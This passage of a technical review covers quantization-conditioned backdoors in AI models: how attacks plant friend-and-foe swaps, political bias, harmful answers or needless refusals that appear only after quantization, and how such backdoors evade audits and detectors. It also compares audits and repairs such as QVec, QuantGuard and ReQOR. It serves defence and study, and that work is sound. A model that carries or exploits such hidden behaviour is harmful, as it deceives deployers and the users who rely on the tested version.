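Accepting a model should require more than "no significant difference", because a small enough test will almost never find one. Kaya counted two versions as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay entirely within 5 points of zero. In the example with six changes against four, 300 prompts give an interval from about −1 to +2 points, so the model passes. With only 30 prompts, the same ten changes give an interval from about −11 to +24 points. The p-value is still 0.75, but the model fails because the test is too small to rule out a large difference.

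A limit of 5 points is too loose for some behaviour. Ferrara used 3 points, and a model that controls payments might need a limit well below 1, which takes thousands of prompts to test. A pass applies only to the behaviour and configuration tested, so changing the format, tool or backend means repeating the audit.

### Which formats to test

Dardini and colleagues' experiments, published in August 2026, show how much an audit's result can depend on the auditor's choice of questions and format. In their first scenario, a model that translates military messages swaps friend and foe once quantized. They prepared two models and had them translate 1,000 artificial messages from English to Ukrainian. BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

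| Model | Format | BLEU | Friend and foe terms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 16-bit | 22.9 | 0% |
| | LLM.int8() | 17.3 | 56.0% |
| | NF4 | 17.2 | 82.3% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 16-bit | 33.4 | 0% |
| | LLM.int8() | 27.1 | 83.3% |
| | NF4 | 31.3 | 85.0% |

When quantized to NF4, the second model lost only two points of BLEU while swapping 85% of the terms. A tester who ran only a quality test would probably have attributed the loss to rounding. Dardini and colleagues argue that testing the quantized models would have exposed the behaviour in every experiment, but only a test that checks how the model translates "hostile" and "friendly" would have done so. The tester has to work out which mistakes would do the most damage in each deployment and write prompts that test for them.

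The second scenario is political bias, which can be present even when no single answer is wrong. Two language models with about one billion weights each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, summarised political texts, and a separate classifier placed each summary on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. Quantization moved Llama's summaries to the right by 0.29 with LLM.int8() and 0.33 with NF4, and Gemma's by 0.22 and 0.24. Scores on five political and legal subjects fell by between one and six points. The shift is measured relative to the 16-bit model, so it doesn't show that the original was neutral. Comparing the two versions can detect the shift without an agreed standard of neutrality, which a test of either version alone would need.

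The group also prepared models for 8-bit quantization and ran them in three 4-bit formats that the attack had not targeted.

| Model | 8-bit (intended) | NF4 | 4-bit integers | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The political bias disappeared or almost disappeared in all three 4-bit formats. In NF4, both models leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

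A tester with the FP4 version of NLLB would have seen 5% of the terms swapped, while someone running the 8-bit version would have seen 84%. Neither the number of bits nor a result from a similar format can replace a test of the format in use. An organisation has to test the format it runs, and a publisher or repository that offers nine formats has to test all nine or say which ones it tested.

Dardini and colleagues suggest testing extra formats as a warning system, because results for untampered versions of a model should be closer together than 5% and 84%. This makes sense if the extra tests take little compute, but agreement between formats is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Some of the attacks described earlier work across many formats at once, and a variant of this attack raised NLLB's NF4 figure from 46% to 72%.

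The percentages are uncertain. Each comes from a single training run, and the messages were artificial and fairly uniform, which may have made the swap easier to teach. NLLB's 8-bit figure is 56% in one experiment and 84% in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. This uncertainty might account for smaller differences, but probably not for one as large as 5% against 84%.

### Checking an adapter on both bases

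*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes an attack that uses a downloaded adapter. The adapter makes correct decisions on the full-precision base model but wrong ones on one class of inputs once the base is quantized. The paper also proposes an audit to detect the attack.

The tester runs the adapter on both the original and the quantized base model, using inputs whose correct answers are known, and counts only the decisions that were acceptable before quantization and unacceptable after it. Improvements on other inputs don't reduce this count. The tester also counts these decisions separately for each group of inputs with the same correct answer, and rejects the adapter if any group exceeds its limit. The grouping is important because an attack that spoils 70% of the decisions in one of nine equally common groups lowers overall accuracy by only about 8 points.

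The study tested this on three adapters (for content moderation, financial sentiment and choosing software functions), using five 4-bit methods and 60 inputs per group. The audit rejected the attacked adapter every time in 14 of the 15 combinations of adapter and method, and 99% of the time in the other. It rejected the honest sentiment adapter 4% of the time and the honest function-choosing adapter 1% of the time under AWQ, and otherwise never rejected an honest adapter.

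These figures come from conditions that favoured the audit. It used the settings the attacker had prepared the adapter for, where the attack changed 48% to 100% of the targeted decisions. With other calibration data or group sizes, the attack sometimes changed as few as 25%, and at 8 bits only 12% to 16%. The audit's limits were 12.5% for content moderation but 50% for the other two tasks, so a weaker attack could easily have passed. A high limit may have been necessary because quantization alone lowered the honest sentiment adapter's score from 96% to 79% under two of the methods. A deployer who finds drift this large might do better to choose another format than to tolerate it.

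### Secret triggers and backdoor detectors

Differential testing works badly when a backdoor activates only if the model is quantized and the input contains a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A million test prompts of 100 random words each would have only about a one in 100 million chance of containing it. Without the trigger, the quantized model behaves much like one without a backdoor, so the test would miss it. Wang and colleagues have already built language models with backdoors that require both conditions.

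Some detectors look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Pandey and Ye tested five of them on image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor, which is triggered by a small white square and works in every format. At 32 bits, only Neural Cleanse found the backdoor, and it did so on both datasets. At 8 bits, none of the five found it, although the square still worked on more than 99% of images and accuracy on ordinary images was unchanged. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse found it on the traffic-sign dataset but not on CIFAR-10.

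For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so its target class needs an unusually small pattern. On the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the target class needed a pattern of size 216, compared with a median of 282. On the 8-bit model, the pattern size was exactly 27.9 for every class.

Pandey and Ye attribute this to the search, which needs gradients to estimate how a small change to the pattern would change the output. Rounded arithmetic gives poor gradients or none. The identical results for all classes suggest that the search broke down, rather than that the backdoor had become harder to see. A tester can probably avoid the problem by converting the rounded weights back to floating point, which keeps their rounded values, and running the detector on the result. The 4-bit experiment did this,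 and its one failure was on a model whose accuracy had dropped from 91% to 53%, too low for practical use.

The other four detectors also failed at 32 bits, at least with their standard settings, so their results can't be used to judge the effect of quantization. Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantizing, which is sensible for an ordinary backdoor. But a quantization-conditioned backdoor may be undetectable at that stage, and the four detectors Ma and colleagues tried in 2021 missed the one they tested. A tester should scan both the original and the quantized model, and treat a clean scan as weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

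### Adding random noise to the weights

Testers can also add small random changes to the original's weights and look for new behaviour. If a planted behaviour stays hidden only because the weights are precisely set, this noise might expose it, whichever quantization format the attacker targeted.

Kaya's experiments give some reason to doubt this. To find out why honest models shift at 4 bits, Kaya made versions of two models with random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors. The real errors had changed harmful compliance by +6.2 points in one model and −10.3 in the other, Llama. Six random versions of each changed it by an average of only +0.4 and −1.1, so the pattern of the errors mattered far more than their size. When Kaya scaled the real errors up and down, the behaviour changed roughly in proportion, and Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant at half their size.

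The same is probably true of planted behaviour, for a geometric reason. In a model with n weights, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length in any particular direction, or about 1/55,000 for three billion weights. Noise as large as the rounding error therefore hardly moves the model towards its quantized version, where the attacker has placed the behaviour. Noise might still expose a backdoor by damaging whatever hides it. The experiments don't rule this out, because Kaya's models had no backdoor.

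Noise is also hard to interpret. Individual random versions of Llama shifted by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a tester would need many versions and a trusted model to compare them with. The method works on any model the tester can run, but each random version requires another full round of tests. Testing one more real quantized format is usually a better use of the time.

### Proving a bound on the difference

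A formal bound would deal with secret triggers, because it covers every input within a stated range, including inputs that nobody has thought of. Since rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, a sum of products of weights w and inputs x can change by at most

(s/2) · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The toy model from the start subtracts one weight from another, which is equivalent to using inputs of 1 and −1. Its result of 0.08 is 0.03 above the threshold for refusing. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, the 8-bit step is about 0.0055. Quantization can then change the result by at most that much, so the 8-bit model is certain to refuse. At 4 bits, the step and the bound are both 0.1. This is more than 0.03, so refusal is not guaranteed, and the 4-bit model complies.

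Bounds become much less useful as networks grow. With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and a rounding step of 0.01, the bound is about 20, while independent rounding errors would typically total about 0.2. The tester can't use the smaller figure, because an attacker may have arranged for the errors to reinforce each other. The worst case also compounds across layers, so if each layer made the bound ten times too large, it would be 10³² times too large after 32 layers.

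More exact methods avoid this by treating the cases where a neuron is active and where it is inactive separately. But 300 neurons that could be in either state allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good software rules out most of them without checking each one, so exact proofs are practical for networks with hundreds or perhaps thousands of neurons, such as a small controller. Küchler and colleagues' batch checker can handle much larger models because it tracks only whose data reaches each output, not how large an error can become. For a language model with billions of weights, a bound built up layer by layer would be too loose to show whether the quantized version still refuses a harmful request.

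## Repairing a suspect model

Several research groups have built repairs that try to produce a quantized model that behaves like the suspect model's well-behaved full-precision version. In tests on language models, the best repairs reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 53% to about 1%, but most of these repairs did almost nothing against a fourth.

*ReQOR* describes a realistic deployer, who has the suspect weights, a machine to quantize them on and a small set of harmless prompts. The deployer has no clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether anyone has attacked it, how they did it or what behaviour they planted. A useful repair has to work without this knowledge, and it shouldn't damage a model that was never attacked.

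### Random noise

The simplest repair is to add a small random number to every weight before quantization. In a compromised model, the attacker has set the weights so that their rounding errors together produce the planted behaviour. The noise pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, which changes their errors and can disrupt that behaviour. Revealing the behaviour is harder, and noise is unlikely to do it.

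The right amount of noise depends on the quantization step. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and about 0.00055 at 8 bits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 is about a fifth of the 8-bit step but a hundredth of the 4-bit step, so it changes far fewer roundings at 4 bits. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) reports results that fit this. With noise of 0.0001, one attack on five image classifiers still worked on 8% to 52% of test images at 8 bits and on 85% to 98% at 4 bits.

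Ten times as much noise lowered these figures to 6–28% at 8 bits and 25–83% at 4 bits. But noise of 0.01 cut one classifier's 8-bit accuracy from 50% to 1%, and in *ReQOR*'s experiments it reduced four language models to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Noise of 0.001 worked well for the language models. Yang and colleagues credit that setting to Egashira and colleagues, who could measure how well each amount worked because they had built the attack themselves.

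### Rounding some weights the other way

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, trace these backdoors to the rule that a tool rounds each weight to the nearest grid value. A tool could also choose the grid value on the other side:

ŵ = s · (⌊w/s⌋ + r)

Here ⌊w/s⌋ is the whole number just below w/s, and r is 0 to round down or 1 to round up. An attacker relies on the tool to choose the nearer value. The group's defence, EFRAP, reverses that choice for some of the weights. (The tampered tool in Chen and colleagues' QuRA attack uses the same freedom to plant a backdoor.)

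The group first tried reversing the roundings with the largest errors in ResNet-18 image classifiers that carried the backdoor of Ma and colleagues. Reversing 10% of them cut the attack success rate to almost zero. Reversing those with the smallest errors worked less well. But at 4 bits, the results varied a lot between models, and accuracy sometimes fell badly.

There are two reasons to start with the large errors. A weight that already lies on a grid value has no rounding error, so it can't contribute to the planted behaviour. Rounding a weight the other way also does less damage when its original error is large. With a step of 0.1, rounding 0.34 to 0.4 instead of 0.3 increases the error from 0.04 to 0.06. Rounding 0.31 to 0.4 instead of 0.3 increases it from 0.01 to 0.09.

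EFRAP therefore searches for a set of reversals that favours weights with large errors but keeps each layer's output on clean data close to that of the full-precision layer. The second condition protects weights that matter for accuracy. The search needs unlabelled clean images equal to about 1% of the data. In the toy model, reversing both roundings turns (0.3, 0.3) into (0.4, 0.2). The difference of 0.2 is well above the threshold of 0.05, so the model refuses again.

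*Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (2024), by much of the same team, describes a related repair that corrects each quantized layer's activations to match the full-precision ones.

Both methods were made for image classifiers, which process each image once. A language model uses each word it writes as input for the next, and *ReQOR* points out that the differences caused by quantization therefore build up over an answer.

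### QVec: subtracting the rounding shift

QVec, the defence that Yang and colleagues proposed in June 2026, needs no search over individual weights. It uses one formula:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

Quantization rounds the original weights W to Q(W), which shifts them by Q(W) − W. QVec first moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, with the number α setting the strength of the correction. The ordinary tool then quantizes the result.

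In the toy model with α = 0.3, rounding shifts the first weight by −0.04, from 0.34 to 0.3. QVec adds 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, giving 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. The second weight goes from 0.26 to 0.248 and rounds to 0.2. The difference between the rounded weights is again 0.2, and the refusal returns.

Only weights near a rounding boundary end up with a different value. If a weight lies at a distance e from its grid value, QVec increases the distance to (1 + α)e. The weight rounds differently only if this exceeds half a step, which means

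e > s / (2(1 + α))

With s = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the limit is about 0.0385. The toy model's weights are 0.04 from the grid value, just over the limit, so they round to a new value. A weight of 0.33 moves to 0.339 and still rounds to 0.3. If weights are spread evenly over their rounding intervals, this setting changes the rounded values of about 23% of them.

A planted behaviour that depends on smaller errors can therefore survive. Suppose the weights were 0.33 and 0.27. The full-precision result would be 0.06, so the model would refuse, but after quantization it would comply. QVec with α = 0.3 would change nothing. Restoring the refusal would require α above 0.67, which in a real network would also change many weights unrelated to the attack.

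QVec can also overshoot. The toy model originally gave 0.08, and it gives 0.2 after the repair. Something similar may have happened to StarCoder-1B, a small code-writing model that Yang and colleagues repaired. In one test its code was secure 49% of the time in full precision, 2.7% after 8-bit quantization and 77% after the repair. The last change is an improvement, but it means the repaired model isn't equivalent to the one that passed the original tests.

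Yang and colleagues interpret the rounding shift as a "malicious task vector", meaning a direction in weight space that encodes the planted behaviour. As evidence, they report that when they shuffled the corrections among the weights of each layer, the shuffled version worked best at an α of about 0.8, while the real one needed only 0.2 to 0.4. But rounding alone could explain this difference. In clean and attacked models alike, the real correction always pushes a weight towards its nearest boundary, whereas a shuffled correction pushes about half the weights away from theirs.

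QVec chooses α by testing several values. For each one, it quantizes the corrected weights and measures accuracy before and after quantization, using MMLU for language models. It discards the value if either accuracy falls below a floor, such as 95% of what it was before the repair. Of the remaining values, it picks the one with the lowest attack success rate. If none passes, α is set to zero and the model stays unrepaired. The method needs no training, but each value of α requires another quantization and another round of tests.

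The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for the repairs on a ResNet-18 classifier for Tiny-ImageNet. It covers Hong and colleagues' 2021 attack and an image version of Egashira and colleagues' 2024 attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on ordinary images.

| Repair | 2021 attack, 8 bits | 2021 attack, 4 bits | 2024 attack, 8 bits | 2024 attack, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
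| None | 99.7%, 60.3% | 99.0%, 58.4% | 98.0%, 60.3% | 96.6%, 58.8% |
| Noise | 4.9%, 59.2% | 99.2%, 55.4% | 28.0%, 61.9% | 56.7%, 56.9% |
| EFRAP | 6.8%, 61.0% | 2.9%, 58.8% | 0.3%, 58.4% | 2.3%, 56.9% |
| Activation correction | 7.3%, 61.0% | 0.3%, 58.7% | 0.5%, 59.6% | 1.6%, 57.6% |
| QVec with a 95% floor | 1.5%, 56.6% | 1.3%, 55.1% | 0.04%, 59.0% | 10.0%, 57.0% |

With a stricter floor of 98%, QVec found no usable α for the last column. The ranking also changes from network to network. On a 4-bit MobileNetV2 for Tiny-ImageNet, the 2024 attack still worked 39% of the time after EFRAP and 1.7% of the time after QVec (with the 98% floor). But on the same type of network for CIFAR-10, it worked 5% of the time after EFRAP and 18% after QVec.

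### QuantGuard and FlipGuard

*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of choosing the roundings to language models. Its defence, QuantGuard, controls the roundings with variables that an optimisation program can adjust gradually. The program balances three aims: reversing roundings with large errors, keeping the model's output probabilities close to the original's, and keeping the weights close to their starting values. The deployer then quantizes the adjusted weights with an unmodified tool.

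QuantGuard needs calibration data and gradients, so it takes more computation than QVec's subtraction, although Zheng and colleagues describe the overhead as low. They tested QuantGuard on six language models in three formats and report that it reduced attack success to about the level of a clean model.

The same four researchers also proposed FlipGuard, which modifies the weights with high rounding errors and needs no gradients. The deployer has to choose a setting called k, presumably the share of weights to change. (An unrelated defence against bit flips, from *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025), is also called FlipGuard.)

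### ReQOR: restoring part of the calculation

ReQOR, published in November 2026, leaves the quantized weights as they are and adds a correction to the output of each layer. The deployer builds the correction in four steps:

1. Quantize the model and let it write up to 16 tokens in reply to each of 50 harmless prompts.
2. Give each full-precision layer the same inputs that its quantized version received, and record how the two outputs differ.
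3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
4. Restore the full-precision result along those directions and leave the rest of the output quantized.

In a layer-by-layer comparison, each layer of the quantized model has to receive the same input as the matching layer of the original, because errors accumulate. By the tenth layer, the quantized model's values have drifted from the original's, so an ordinary comparison of the two models would mix the tenth layer's rounding error with errors from the nine layers before it.

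A layer's output is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change across that list. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, sorts the directions by how much of the recorded difference each accounts for. If f_F is the full-precision layer, f_Q the quantized one and z the input, the repaired layer computes

f(z) = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z))P

The matrix P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. If the columns of B are those directions, P = BBᵀ.

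The formula doesn't require the full-precision layer at run time. These layers only multiply inputs by weights and add a constant, so most of the work can be done in advance. Without the constant, the correction is (zK)Bᵀ, where K = (W_F − W_Q)ᵀB. The deployer stores K and B as an adapter, which resembles a QLoRA adapter but is calculated directly instead of trained.

The toy model's output is a single number, so it has only one direction. K holds the two rounding errors, 0.04 and −0.04. The inputs are 1 and −1, so the correction is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Adding this to the quantized result of 0 gives exactly the original 0.08.

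For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, storing 32 directions takes 262,144 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for the layer's weights. ReQOR can also restore every direction that appeared in the recorded differences, which removes more of the planted behaviour but needs much more memory.

Other researchers had already developed similar corrections to recover accuracy lost in quantization. *ReQOR* proves that, with the same inputs and under ideal conditions, its correction is identical to those of two such methods, QERA and EoRA. The source of the inputs matters a great deal. In one test with a single direction, the attack still succeeded 6.7% of the time when an exact version of QERA used inputs from the full-precision model, but never when the inputs came from text that the quantized model had written. A deployer who already has one of these tools may therefore need to change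 only the calibration step.

### What differs inside an attacked model

*ReQOR* uses the same measurements to compare three attacked models with clean versions of them. Quantization changed the layers' outputs 15% to 21% more in the attacked models, and the changes were concentrated in fewer directions. The table gives the share of the total squared difference that lay along the strongest direction.

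| Model | Planted behaviour | Clean version | Attacked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Inserted content | 25.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful answers | 22.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Needless refusals | 16.2% | 32.0% |

The strongest direction also differed between the clean and attacked versions, with an overlap of only 0.13 to 0.33 on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The number of directions involved hardly changed.

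In these three cases, restoring the strongest direction in each layer reduced attack success to zero in all three formats. Restoring 32 random directions instead left it at 64%, 12% and 85%, not far below the rates of 76%, 18% and 89% without a defence. So the planted behaviour depended on a small part of what quantization changed, and harmless prompts were enough to find it.

This might one day lead to a detector that needs neither a trigger nor a list of suspected behaviours. For now, there are only three pairs of models, and the clean versions differ a lot from one another, so a tester without a clean copy for comparison couldn't tell whether 28% was suspicious.

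### How the repairs compare

*ReQOR* contains the broadest comparison on language models. It covers four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights each, and the same three behaviours and three attacks that Song and colleagues compared. It tests nearly all of the 36 combinations in 8-bit integer, NF4 and FP4 formats. A separate test uses Zhan and colleagues' outlier attack.

The table's second column gives the average success rate over the 36 combinations, and the third gives the highest rate for any one combination. The fourth gives the range of MMLU changes across the four models, in percentage points, compared with the unrepaired quantized model.

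| Repair | Average success | Highest success | Change in MMLU | Success of the outlier attack | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 100% | – | 68.17% | – |
| Noise of 0.001 | 1.0% | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.67% | None |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 0.9% | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.58% | None |
| QuantGuard | 2.3% | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.42% | None |
| FlipGuard, k = 15% | 6.7% | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 | Not tested | None |
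| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.7% | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.92% | 3% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.9% | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.33% | 74% |

Before quantization, the attacked models showed the planted behaviour in 1.4% of cases on average, so several repairs, including plain noise, did as well as could be expected against the three older attacks. Against these attacks, the repairs differ more in how much they reduce accuracy than in how much of the behaviour they remove.

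QuantGuard works better than its highest rate, 63%, suggests. That rate comes from a version of Gemma that the attack had damaged so badly that it scored only 25% on MMLU before quantization, and nobody would deploy such a model. Excluding that case, QuantGuard's average is 0.6%, the lowest in the table.

Averages over three formats also hide some failures. In the hardest case for ReQOR, an 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 55% of harmless requests, while the full-precision model had refused none. Restoring all the recorded directions lowered the rate only to 31%. The rate rose to 74% after FlipGuard and to 84% after noise of 0.0001, but QuantGuard brought it down to 1.3%. A deployer therefore has to test the model again after repairing it, because a repair that usually works can strengthen the behaviour in a particular model.

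A deployer might also repair every downloaded model as a precaution, so the effect on clean models matters. Restoring all directions with ReQOR raised the average MMLU score of four clean quantized models from 59.3% to 60.7%. QuantGuard and QVec changed each model's score by less than a point. FlipGuard lowered the scores by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and adding noise of 0.001 lowered Gemma's score by 2.4 points.

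### Why the outlier attack defeats most repairs

Changing the roundings doesn't help when the outlier attack has made the quantization step too coarse. With a step of 1, both of the toy model's weights round to 0. With α = 0.3, QVec moves them to 0.442 and 0.338, which are still below the boundary at 0.5, so they round to 0 again and the model complies. Noise of 0.001 is too small to move either weight to the boundary.

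ReQOR can use values off the grid because its adapter stores numbers at higher precision. In the toy model, the adapter stores the missing 0.34 and 0.26, which brings the result back to 0.08.

The table's figures for this attack are averages over eight combinations of model, behaviour and format. Restoring 32 directions almost removed the behaviour in six of them, but in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the study, it left attack success at 22% with NF4 and 29% with FP4. Restoring all directions left attack success at 1.3% or less in all eight. Larger models may need more than 32 directions, though Qwen2.5-7B was also the only model in this test whose planted behaviour was giving harmful answers.

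Memory is the main drawback of restoring everything. Averaged over the four models in the main comparison, the originals took 9.74 gigabytes at 32 bits and the quantized versions took 2.81. The adapter with 32 directions raised the quantized figure to 2.90, and the one with all directions raised it to 4.90. A deployer with that much memory could instead run the original at 16 bits, which would take about 4.87 gigabytes and leave the planted behaviour dormant.

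One compromise is to calibrate on fewer prompts, which makes the adapter smaller because the number of recorded directions depends on how much text the quantized model writes during calibration. For Qwen2.5-3B under the 2024 attack, 50 prompts produced a 2,653-megabyte adapter that reduced the attack success rate to 0.4%, while 10 prompts produced a 570-megabyte adapter that reduced it to 0.8%. Nobody has tested the smaller adapter against the outlier attack.

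### Why two papers disagree about QVec

Yang and colleagues conclude that QVec preserves performance, but *ReQOR* reports that it lowers MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each study chose α.

*ReQOR* used the original study's value of α = 0.3 for every model. In more than a dozen cases this left the quantized model with an MMLU score below 30%. One version of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 64% to 25%. QVec's own procedure would have rejected such a value, because accuracy was far below the floor. These cases also make QVec look better in one respect, since a model that can no longer answer questions rarely gives harmful answers.

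Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each model, with attack success as the final criterion. They also used models on which a loss is harder to see. StarCoder-1B scored about 25% on MMLU from the start, which is chance level, so its score had little room to fall. For Gemma-2B with inserted content, the score fell by about one point in two formats, but in NF4 it fell from 38.9% to 31.9%, a relative loss of 18%. A floor of 95% of the original score would have ruled that out.

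The damage seems specific to attacked models, because α = 0.3 lowered the clean models' scores by less than a point. A likely reason is that the attacks leave many weights close to a rounding boundary, so QVec changes far more than the 23% expected if the weights were spread evenly.

Neither approach fits a deployer who doesn't know what behaviour to look for. To measure attack success, the deployer would need to know, for example, that the model advertises a particular restaurant chain. Yang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective, which conflicts with the last step of their procedure. Choosing the amount of noise or FlipGuard's k raises the same problem.

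A deployer who has found one bad behaviour through differential testing can use it to choose a repair setting, but a second behaviour might survive unnoticed. If testing has found nothing, a reasonable rule would be to use the strongest correction that keeps accuracy above the required minimum, though neither study tested this. QuantGuard and ReQOR avoid the problem because they can run with fixed settings, which matters more in practice than the small differences in success rates.

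### What the tests leave open

All these results come from people testing their own methods or comparing them with rivals, on models with at most seven billion weights. *ReQOR* used 150 prompts for each behaviour and format. A result of zero in 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which could be far too high for an assistant that handles thousands of requests a day.

The language-model tests also covered only the three simplest formats. QVec assumes that the quantization tool rounds every weight to the nearest value, so GPTQ is outside its stated scope. Attacks on GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF files already exist, but the comparison doesn't show whether any repair works in those formats. A repair depends on where the rounding boundaries lie, so a publisher who offers nine GGUF types would probably have to repair and test each one separately.

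The image defences worked against backdoors that need a secret trigger, but *ReQOR* considers only language models that misbehave on ordinary requests. Its adapter is based on harmless prompts, which may not reveal the directions that need restoring if a planted behaviour affects the model's internal values only when a trigger is present.

There is little evidence about attackers who know which repair to expect. Li and colleagues report that EFRAP resists potential attacks of this kind. Yang and colleagues designed an attack against QVec and found that QVec still cut inserted content in Gemma-2B from 89.7% to 0.33% of answers. On a 4-bit image classifier, QVec cut the attack's success rate only from 50% to 20%, though the attack had already lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 53%. People who build a defence have little reason to look for the strongest attack on it. The outlier attack,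 which appeared a month before QVec and wasn't aimed at it, was far more effective. *ReQOR* doesn't test attackers who adapt to its method.

None of these repairs protects against a malicious quantization tool. QVec and QuantGuard prepare the weights before the tool runs, so the tool can still plant a backdoor. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. If the original weights are clean, they can be quantized again with a trusted tool. The comparison in *ReQOR* also leaves out attacks carried by an adapter on clean base weights, such as the one in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. The obvious remedy for such attacks is to remove the adapter.

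### When to discard the model instead

If the evidence suggests that somebody planted the behaviour deliberately, and another model can do the job, the deployer should discard the suspect one. Every repair described here treats the full-precision model as the standard of good behaviour, but in this case the attacker supplied that model and could also have given it an ordinary backdoor, which works in every format when a secret trigger appears. Neither a successful repair nor running the original at 16 bits would remove that backdoor. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) presents a method for image classifiers that aims to remove both ordinary backdoors and those activated by quantization, but the repairs for language models aren't designed to do this.

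Fine-tuning the model on trusted data isn't a reliable repair either. It worked against hardware-triggered backdoors, but the attack of Dong and colleagues can survive it.

Replacing a suspect model with a smaller clean one may also give better performance than repairing it. After repair with QVec, the attacked versions of Qwen2.5-3B averaged 55.2% on MMLU. A clean, quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about half as many weights, scored 57.8%, so it was both safer and slightly more capable.

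Repair makes more sense when the deployer has good reason to trust the publisher and the change looks like an accident of quantization. Even then, a higher-precision format is the simpler remedy if there is enough memory. *ReQOR* measured only general knowledge and truthfulness on clean models, so it isn't clear whether the method also restores refusals that a clean model has lost through quantization. A deployer who uses it for this should run the full differential test on the repaired model, with its adapter attached, and reject the model if the refusals haven't returned.

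## Making sure the tested model is the one that runs

An audit is only useful if the audited model is the one that later answers users. An operator who has the model's files can check this easily. When the model runs behind a provider's API, which customers send requests to over the internet, outsiders have much weaker evidence, especially about the number format.

### Digests, signatures and provenance records

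A digest is a short number, often 256 bits long, that software computes from the contents of a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the tester records the digests and the server recomputes them before loading the model, a match shows that the files are the same. (It doesn't show that two machines will behave alike, as the chip and compiler attacks demonstrated.)

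A signature lets anyone check who signed a model, as well as whether its files have changed. To make one, the publisher lists the digests of all the model's files and signs the list with a private key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that does this for models of any format and size. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the project's signing standard.

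People can sign other claims too. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, describes provenance claims, which record the process and inputs that produced a model, and property claims, such as a test score. All signed claims depend on the signer's honesty and competence. CoSAI states that signing doesn't in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

A publisher who has prepared weights to misbehave after quantization can sign them like any others. The provenance record of the conversion may also be accurate, since the uploader can be honest and the tool can work correctly.

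Digests also can't link a quantized model to its original. The two files' digests are unrelated, and different originals can produce the same quantized file, as with the toy model. CoSAI therefore wants producers to sign every derived model separately, including quantized ones. It recommends checking signatures right after download and ideally again just before loading, since somebody could alter the file in between.

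Sharif goes further in an internet-draft, which is an individual proposal, not a standard. It proposes signing both full-precision and quantized weights, and tying signing keys to particular deployed copies of a model. The draft cites an 88.7% success rate for attacks on quantized models, apparently a misreading of the percentage-point rise in the GGUF study. Signing would not have stopped the attack in that study, because the attacker was the publisher.

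### Who should quantize the model

| Choice | Whom or what the user trusts, besides the original weights | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantize in-house | The quantization tool and any calibration data | The model that this tool produces |
| Use the developer's quantized release | The developer's tool and release process | The released file |
| Use a stranger's conversion | The uploader, and the uploader's tool, machine and calibration data | That exact file |

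Users who quantize a model themselves control the tool's version and settings, but this doesn't protect them against weights prepared to misbehave after quantization. The tool is also usually a download that someone could have tampered with.

The developer's own quantized release is often the better choice, because it involves no new party. Many people run the same file, so someone else may notice a fault, and the developer can test that file before signing it. A buyer should ask whether the developer tested the quantized file, since a published safety score may come from tests of the 16-bit version.

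Using a model that a stranger has converted requires the most trust. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can even let an attacker run code on the user's machine. If the uploader names the tool version, settings and calibration data, the user can repeat the conversion and compare the digests of the two files. Matching digests show that the uploader added nothing. A mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because a small difference in software can also change the file.

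Some developers release large models in low precision, as DeepSeek did with R1. Users who run such a model in its released format won't trigger a backdoor that depends on further quantization. But many users will still quantize it further, to 4 bits. Testers may also have no higher-precision version to compare it with, which makes a differential test impossible.

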